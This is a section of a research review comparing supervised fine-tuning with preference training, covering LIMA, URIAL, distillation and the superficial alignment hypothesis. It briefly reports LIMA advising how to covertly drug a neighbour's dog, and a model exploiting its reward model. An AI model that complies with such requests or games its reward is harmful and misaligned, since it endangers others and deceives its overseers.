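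The comparison with DaVinci003 is the most favourable to SFT, because DaVinci003 had RLHF and still lost to LIMA more often than it won. But the two models were built on different base models, so the result may be due as much to LLaMA's pretraining as to the demonstrations. The researchers did not compare LIMA with a version that also had preference training, which would have shown what LIMA lacked without it. The study does show that a good base model fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations could compete with some commercial assistants of early 2023.

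LIMA also beat a LLaMA 65B model that the researchers had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written demonstrations. Both started from the same base model, so this comparison is better evidence that the choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number.

### How often LIMA failed

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them with another model's. They found that 44 (88%) met the request, including 25 they judged excellent, and six failed. If each request had an independent 12% chance of failure, a user who made ten requests would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one failure. An 88% success rate is impressive for so little training, but it is well short of what most people would call reliable.

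Most of those 50 prompts resembled something in the training data, at least in format. The researchers collected 20 that did not, including requests for a stand-up routine and a pizza order. Four answers failed, seven passed and nine were excellent. The failure rate was somewhat higher than on the 50 prompts, but 20 prompts are too few to show whether the difference is real.

LIMA had more trouble with conversations. Its 1,000 demonstrations each had a single question and answer, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. In one, it said Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon, then wrote a story in which Buzz Aldrin stepped out first.

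The researchers then added 30 conversations to the training data, ten they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from comments on Stack Exchange, and trained again from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They had a similar result with document structure. LIMA was poor at requests such as a marketing plan with named sections, but it improved greatly after they added six demonstrations with formatting constraints, none of them a marketing plan.

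These gains suggest that the base model could already hold a conversation or follow an outline, and needed only a few examples of when to do so. The original 1,000 demonstrations did not make the model reliable in conversation, and the researchers fixed this only after testing for it. A developer who didn't run such a test could miss the failure.

LIMA's training data included 13 demonstrations that refused a harmful request in full or in part. The researchers tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, but only 6 of 10 when the user had malicious intent. LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address, but did much worse when the harm was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural", it recommended an antihistamine, explained how to give it, and claimed to have used it on dogs before. Thirty prompts are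 too few to establish how often such a model is unsafe, but four failures in ten malicious requests is a poor result.

The researchers acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. The comparison with other assistants could not measure this, because each model answered each prompt only once.

### Which demonstrations help

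To find out why so few demonstrations worked, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, the researchers compared models trained on 2,000 demonstrations from Stack Exchange and 2,000 from wikiHow. Both sites had good answers, but every wikiHow prompt was a "how to" question, and the Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers note that the sites also differ in other ways. To test quality, they compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the score by half a point. To test quantity, they repeatedly doubled the filtered data, up to 16 times the original amount, and the score stayed flat.

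The filter in the quality test removed answers with low votes as well as answers in the wrong style, so some of the half-point difference may come from the voters' judgments, which are an indirect form of preference feedback. In the quantity test, all the extra data came from one source and ChatGPT graded only helpfulness, so the flat score doesn't rule out gains on tasks with right and wrong answers.

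Later studies mostly agree that adding more of the same data is a poor way to improve a model. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a larger dataset does not guarantee a better model, and that the range of topics and the amount of information in each example predict held-out loss well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that combining varied prompts with worked reasoning was enough for SFT to generalize to tasks harder than those in the training data.

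Quality is harder to define than diversity. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) simply took the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on this set beat the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's set in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. GPT-3.5 had scored most of these long answers 3.5 out of 5, so selecting only high-scoring answers would have excluded them.

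A bias toward long answers in GPT-4's judgments is unlikely to explain this result, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. Human judges who were told to ignore length also preferred the model trained on the longest answers to one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71% of 425 comparisons. Long training answers may help because they contain more for the model to learn from, but length alone is not enough, since LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as those in the rival set.

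*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) supports the idea that long answers help. With the total number of tokens fixed, examples whose answers were long relative to their prompts lowered held-out loss faster. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both OpenAI and the LIMA researchers found that held-out loss was a bad guide to the quality of answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view that demonstrations with longer step-by-step reasoning are better, but also cites work in which accuracy began to fall once the reasoning became too long.

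Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite their 1,000 answers. They compared the results with models that had preference training, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo:

| Training of Llama-2-7B | Demonstrations | Preference examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's set | 1,000 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Longest Alpaca answers | 1,000 | 0 | 3.2% |
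| The same, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 6.0% |
| The same, with noise added in training | 1,000 | 0 | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta) | 27,000 | 3 million | 5.0% |
| Tulu-2-DPO (Allen Institute for AI) | 326,000 | 64,000 | 8.2% |

On one benchmark, a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations beat Llama-2-Chat, which was trained with three million preference examples. However, the demonstration set got its biggest improvement from GPT-3.5, which had preference training itself. Llama-2-Chat also did better on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The best of these 1,000-example models scored 4.28, while the same group later reported 6.53 for Llama-2-Chat. The scores come from separate papers, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

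### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA explains its results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly sets the style. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough. LIMA's success fits this prediction but does not prove the hypothesis, because a small dataset could also teach the model something new.

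In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by having a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose rankings differed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts. The models also differed most often near the start of the answer.

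This is good evidence that most of the factual content was available before fine-tuning. However, it exaggerates how alike the models are, because the base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words. In an answer of 200 tokens, the two would still disagree on about 45, and each disagreement could change the text that follows. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

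"Stylistic" tokens can also affect more than style. If a user asks how to poison someone, an answer that begins with "Sorry" will probably differ from one that begins with "Sure" in everything that follows. A small change in token probabilities can therefore greatly affect safety.

### Getting an assistant without training

If a base model already has the abilities it needs, a good prompt might be enough to bring them out. Lin and colleagues wrote one with general instructions and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all, and called the method URIAL. They tested it on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded five aspects of the answers to ordinary prompts from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower with URIAL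 (4.33) than its RLHF version did (4.47).

URIAL raised Llama-2-70B's safety score to 4.96, from 1.50 when the prompt contained only the request in a simple template. The URIAL prompt instructs the model to be harmless, and one of its three sample answers responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money. So the base model could recognise many harmful requests, but did not refuse them by default.

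Lin and colleagues modelled their three samples on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, with numbered lists and a friendly summary. They suspected that those assistants had learned to write lists from human feedback. If so, this experiment also relied indirectly on preference feedback.

Lin and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, and the result held up less well elsewhere. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with the official tuned models on MT-Bench:

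| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned models on the first turn only with the two base models in the top rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored lower on the second turn with every base model, by nearly four points with GPT-4. A prompt with single-turn samples has much the same weakness as LIMA had before 30 conversations were added to its training data, and adding two-turn samples to the prompt also helped. Some of the tuned models had preference training, so the gap can't be attributed to SFT alone.

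To isolate the effect of SFT, Zhao and colleagues compared putting demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using from 3 to 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two methods had almost identical scores in the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better in the second.

They also found that part of URIAL's success came from how the software chose tokens. When it always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no sample answers in the prompt, and about 7.00 with URIAL. At other settings the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's score hardly changed. This may be the more important result for reliability, because fine-tuning made good answers the norm even when the software sampled more randomly.

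### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues removed even more of the training signal by fine-tuning base models on LIMA's answers with every prompt replaced by an empty string, so the models could not learn which answer belonged to which question. An AI judge compared their responses with those of models given ordinary SFT on the full LIMA set. The answer-only version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without fine-tuning won 2.4% of the time.

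The likely explanation is that the base model already connected questions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of answers from Alpaca and checked whether the model gave the one that belonged to the question a higher probability. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model did not tend to write answers like these, but training on the answers alone gave it that tendency.

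Fine-tuning on some narrow tasks also helped the model answer general requests. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests after training only on school maths problems, and 22.9% after training only on poems. Training on chess games did not help, because the model replied to almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues then wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's token probabilities. The rules made the answer gradually more likely to end, made repeated tokens less likely, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular words. The base model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons without any fine-tuning.

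These experiments are strong evidence that a base model is already close to following instructions. Meta may have included instruction data in Llama 2's pretraining, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main tests on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. However, the LIMA-trained Llama-2-7B used as the opponent was weak, since a model of that kind won only 2.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo. Nearly matching this opponent shows that a model can follow instructions, but doesn't show that it follows them well.

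Evidence from inside models is similarly mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their SFT versions, before any preference training. In OLMo2-32B, the two versions' internal activity stayed very similar through most of the layers and diverged sharply in the last few, which makes the change look superficial. But OLMo2-7B did better on maths problems when the researchers fine-tuned only the middle layers than when they tuned every layer, so the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where learning helps most.

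### Where more demonstrations keep helping

The hypothesis runs into more trouble on tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of demonstrations, from 100 up to as many as 10,000 or so. The tasks were maths, coding, following instructions, and questions that need several facts in sequence. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

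$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of demonstrations and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of $D$ multiplies $P$ by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, for example, doubling the data would raise a score of 40% to about 46%. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but there was no sign of the early plateau that *LIMA* reported. It was also less regular for following instructions than for maths or coding.

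Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 demonstrations, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. A developer who saw correctly formatted answers after 100 demonstrations could easily conclude that the model had learned the task.

A model used as a judge can prefer answers for their conversational style even when most of them are wrong. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations or 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%.

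That result should lower confidence in every win rate based on an AI judge, including those for URIAL and answer-only training, although GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on questions that need several facts. The result doesn't apply directly to *LIMA*'s main results, which came from human judges, but a crowd worker who doesn't check the arithmetic could make the same mistake.

It is less clear whether the extra maths data taught the model to reason or only helped it use what it had learned in pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT can do either, because good demonstrations may contain behaviour that the model would never have produced itself. A rising score is consistent with both explanations, but it refutes the stronger claim that a small number of examples is enough to get a model's best performance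 on every task.

### Measuring superficiality in kilobytes

Part of the disagreement comes from the hypothesis itself, which never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity one can estimate, the length of the shortest program that performs a task to a given standard. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

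$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The hypothesis then claims that many tasks which would need a very long program on their own need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can calculate the shortest program length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. Some contained a compressed prompt with worked examples, as in URIAL. Others contained compressed training data and the code to fine-tune on it, or a small set of additional model parameters. Measuring program length puts the evidence from prompts and small datasets on a single scale.

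The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. One of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. On instruction following, every model reached its best score with a program of a little over a megabyte.

These figures help reconcile the earlier results. Half a kilobyte is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from nothing, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. But raising the score from 72% to 78% took roughly 300 times as much information, which is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more demonstrations keep helping. Both results can hold under the new definition because the two scores count as different targets.

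The program lengths include the finished program but not the data, computation or human effort that went into finding it. These can be substantial, since a researcher might need thousands of examples to discover a good half-kilobyte prompt. The lengths also exclude the standard software libraries that the program calls.

The same method shows more clearly what training after pretraining adds. Before this later training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. Afterwards its best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The later training made it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining had made possible. This matters for an assistant because users typically supply only a short request and can't be expected to find the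 right prompt or fine-tune the model first.

The drop may be partly specific to these benchmarks, since the developers had included GSM8K's training data in the later training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with finished models, so the figures don't separate the effects of SFT from those of any training that followed it.

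## Experiments in which a stronger model writes the demonstrations

*LIMA* used 1,000 carefully chosen answers. Other groups got their answers more cheaply by collecting prompts and having a stronger assistant respond to them, then ran ordinary SFT on the results. Researchers call this procedure *distillation*, the stronger model the *teacher*, and the model being trained the *student*.

### Alpaca

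In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed that this could be done for less than $600. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples from 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, and had it write 52,000 more for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on these took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Alpaca itself was trained only with SFT, although its teacher, which appears as DaVinci003 in *LIMA*'s comparisons, had been trained with RLHF.

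Five of the researchers then compared answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, chance could move Alpaca's share of wins by about seven percentage points either way, but even a narrow loss would have been surprising for a model this small.

Despite the tie, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with its teacher, text-davinci-003. For example, it said that the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974. They said Alpaca was not ready for general use because they had not built adequate safety measures. They later closed the public demo, partly because their content filters were not good enough.

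### Why imitations of ChatGPT looked better than they were

Other imitation models soon followed, and some of their developers reported near parity with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such results held up under closer evaluation. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. They then fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

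About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. *LIMA*'s figure also included ties. The researchers had removed coding questions because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

Tests with known answers gave a different result. On general knowledge, coding and factual questions, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more ChatGPT data did not help. The scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, show the pattern, along with an exception to it:

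| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to varied prompts | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad range of its answers lowered both student models' scores, but training on a small set of questions similar to the test's closed more than half the gap between the larger model's base score and ChatGPT's.

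Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match to the reference, so a correct but chatty answer could get no credit. Learning the expected format could also explain some of the gain from training on short answers, since 6,000 examples are unlikely to have covered many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The result is therefore better evidence that broad imitation added no knowledge than that it destroyed any.

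The crowd workers were impressed because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% rate for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of base LLaMA's answers and 98% of the student's.

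One prompt asked how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older method, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the student's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could not easily have told which answer was right.

Improving the base model helped, even though adding imitation data had not. Benchmark scores and the ratings GPT-4 gave both rose steadily with the size of the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers who wanted to match ChatGPT should improve pretraining, because closing the gap by imitation would take far more, and more varied, data than anyone had collected. They also warned that imitating a more knowledgeable model might train a weaker one to guess, a risk that other researchers have tested directly.

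Imitation did pass on some of ChatGPT's caution. With more training data, the students continued offensive prompts with less toxic text and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had put considerable work into that behaviour, and the students learned it through ordinary SFT on conversations people had posted online.

### A better teacher instead of AI feedback

The imitation study did not test whether preference training would have improved the students. By early 2024, many developers of open models were adding it as a second stage, with another language model judging the answers. Typically, they ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. The second stage brought large gains, which developers took as evidence for preference training.

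Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the two stages used models of different strength. The student received no information from GPT-4 until the second stage, so the gain might come from GPT-4 rather than from learning by comparison. To separate the two explanations, they used the same prompts throughout, about 46,000 single-turn requests from ShareGPT, and varied which model wrote the answers and which model (the *critic*) judged them.

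For the two-stage method, they ran SFT on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts and then DPO on the critic's preferences for the other 90%. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, because this worked better than two answers from the student. For SFT alone, they used the teacher's answers to all the prompts. This gave SFT ten times as many demonstrations, but in a check with Llama 7B, using all the prompts instead of 10% hardly improved the result.

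They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. GPT-4 judged the models trained with GPT-4's feedback, and Claude judged those trained with Claude's. This favoured the two-stage method, which trained the student on the preferences of the same model that later graded it.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude helped, often raising the win rate by more than ten percentage points. GPT-4's feedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate by 14.4 points. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage method on every base model, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. SFT on Claude's answers did the same when Claude was the judge. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and supplied the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

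Llama 7B was the exception among the base models in how much it benefited from feedback, though not in how much it benefited from a better teacher. GPT-4's feedback improved it only slightly. To test whether Llama 7B's own answers were too poor to learn from, Sharma and colleagues trained it on preferences between pairs that included Mistral 7B's answers instead. Its win rate went from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's. The limit seems to lie more in the base model than in the preference data. Gudibande and colleagues also attributed the limit on imitation to the base model.

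The researchers repeated part of the experiment with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The best of five settings improved Mistral 7B by only 3.4 points. They think their limited computing budget may explain why PPO improved the model so much less than DPO did, so the result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. They also report a figure of about 20 points for SFT on GPT-4's answers, but their wording doesn't make clear whether this is SFT's gain or its lead over PPO.

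A toy model shows how imitation can beat preference feedback. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher usually gives answers near the 80th percentile and a weak student near the 40th. SFT moves the student to the teacher's range, with some spread. Preference training on pairs of the student's own answers also improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent answers and so give the reward model little information about them.

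Unlike in the toy model, every pair in the real experiment included an answer from the teacher. When the teacher was GPT-4, the critic presumably preferred its answer to the student's most of the time. Such comparisons mostly train the student to write more like GPT-4, which SFT has already trained it to do. Feedback should add more once the student can sometimes write better answers than the teacher, as Sharma and colleagues also expect.

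These results do not contradict OpenAI's finding that RLHF beat SFT on human demonstrations. A contractor may not have the time or knowledge to write a long, detailed answer, but may still prefer one when it appears next to a short one. GPT-4 can readily write the kind of answer it rates highly. Comparisons can also lose their cost advantage when a language model makes them, because reading two answers may take more computation than writing one.

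The study's main weakness is that GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. It may favour answers that resemble its own, which would benefit a student trained on its answers. AlpacaEval is also a poor measure of accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues later showed that GPT-4o could strongly prefer a model whose maths answers were mostly wrong, so a tie on AlpacaEval does not establish that two models are equally reliable. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to following instructions and suggest that AI feedback may still be useful for safety.

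### Students of a reasoning model

Distillation later produced much larger gains in reasoning than Gudibande and colleagues had found. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. Most of its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, scores from an automatic check such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a test suite. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on demonstrations from this work, using SFT alone.

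These students were based on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 demonstrations and did better than small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest students beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on maths and coding tasks.

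The toy model may explain why imitation did better than reinforcement learning here. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model being trained sometimes writes one. DeepSeek says its large base model learned during pretraining to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from. A small model probably produces fewer plausible solutions to hard problems, but a teacher's demonstrations can show it solutions it would almost never reach alone.

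*DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of 804,745 demonstrations, very probably the one used for the students:

| Subject | Demonstrations | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General requests | 177,812 | 1,420 |

This comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

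The success of these students is therefore compatible with the earlier failure. Three-quarters of the demonstrations were about maths or code, the subjects on which the students then did well. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation worked when the demonstrations resembled the test. The newer demonstrations showed complete working, not just a polished answer. The base models were also stronger, and Alibaba appears to have included question-and-answer data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. These results don't show how much each difference contributed.

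### Reasoning compared with reliability as an assistant

A high maths score does not show that a model follows instructions or gives useful answers to ordinary requests. The best available clue to what the R1 students lack comes from DeepSeek's tests of its own large model at successive stages. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no SFT. The main model went through SFT on a few thousand demonstrations, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT on the 800,000 demonstrations, and a last round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards:

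| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (AI judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
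| ArenaHard (AI judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero could solve hard maths problems but was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed fewer than half of the IF-Eval prompts in full. The model fine-tuned on a few thousand demonstrations scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval but 19 points lower on AIME. Similarly, in the small-dataset experiments, a few examples were enough to change how a model responded but not to get its best performance on hard problems.

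The students' training most closely matches the large model's second SFT stage. After that stage, a final round of reinforcement learning added less than two points to the large model's scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench, though it raised its rating on Codeforces, a programming site, from 1,746 to 2,029. It added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on ArenaHard. If a student falls short in the same way, its reasoning may be close to what its base model allows, while its ordinary answers remain clearly worse than they could be.

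Those last gains probably overstate the improvement in reliability. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons by DeepSeek-V3, its general assistant, using a prompt from ArenaHard. The reward was therefore close to what ArenaHard measures. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward model. But scores on IF-Eval and SimpleQA also rose by 5.2 points each, and these benchmarks don't depend on a judge's preferences. The final round also included more reasoning problems, so the gains can't all be attributed to the preference rewards.

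A student model could easily pick up weaknesses from the demonstrations. Nearly all are single exchanges, and DeepSeek says this may limit R1 in longer conversations, as it limited LIMA at first. R1 sometimes reasons at length about simple questions, and it may answer in English when the user wrote in another language. It also performs worse when a prompt includes worked examples. A student trained only to reproduce R1's answers gets no separate signal to correct these weaknesses.

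### What the students inherit from preference training

Alpaca's teacher had preference training, as did ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, so models fine-tuned on their answers meet only the loose definition of training without preference feedback. The imitation models' refusals are the clearest example of behavior passed on from the teachers' preference training.

The R1 students are a more mixed case. About 600,000 of the demonstrations are reasoning problems, written by a checkpoint that had not yet trained on preference rewards. DeepSeek selected these answers mainly for correctness. Preferences still had some influence, because people had rewritten some of the earliest reasoning in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3, which had preference training, helped refine those examples and check some later answers. For maths and code, though, the training that led from base model to student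 depended far more on correctness than on preferences.

The general demonstrations, which matter most for an everyday assistant, came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data and from newer material that DeepSeek-V3 helped to write. They make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. The rest of the training data depends less on preferences, but it is also weaker evidence on whether demonstrations alone can produce a reliable assistant.

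Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the answers matters more than the form of the training signal, at least for single requests. If people could write tens of thousands of answers as good as GPT-4's, SFT on them might work as well as SFT on GPT-4's did, but no experiment here tested that. Distillation needs a teacher better than the student, and, as Gudibande and colleagues point out, the teacher's abilities roughly limit the student's. A developer that already has the strongest model must improve it by other means, as DeepSeek did with verifiable rewards.

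## Experiments on answers that contain facts the base model does not know

A correct answer can be a bad demonstration if it contains facts the base model does not know. Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a weaker model to copy a more knowledgeable one might teach it to guess. John Schulman of OpenAI had applied similar reasoning to SFT in general in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg took this to be the main reason an assistant needs reinforcement learning.

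### How a correct answer could teach guessing

Schulman's example, as The Decoder reported it, is a question about the name of the *Star Wars* spin-off film about Han Solo. The demonstration gives the right answer, "Solo". If the pretraining text covered the film, the model already has the fact, and training teaches it to state facts it has learned. If not, the model has no basis for the answer, but training still rewards it for giving one.

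The argument applies only to questions that a model answers from memory, so InstructGPT's hallucination figures don't test it. Goldberg sees two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalise and learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

He argues that people who write demonstrations can't avoid this because they can't tell which facts the model knows. A stronger model writing the demonstrations can't tell either. A student trained on GPT-4's answers learns to state facts that only GPT-4 knows, and it may also learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know.

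Schulman argued that adding demonstrations that say "I don't know" teaches a model to decline but not when to decline. Goldberg gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people. Reinforcement learning could do better because it scores the model's own answers. A model that guesses is often wrong, so over time guessing receives less reward than declining.

Goldberg and Schulman both expected difficulties with reward-based training. Goldberg pointed out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so it needs some SFT first. Schulman said that a reward model trained on rankings learns which answer is better but not by how much, and that human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right".

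Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong. The argument assumes that nobody can find out what a model knows, and that the model learns to guess, when it might learn the missing fact instead. A commenter, KastanDay, questioned the second assumption, arguing that fine-tuning should be able to add facts just as pretraining does if it updates every parameter. Researchers have since tested both assumptions.

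### Grading what a model knows

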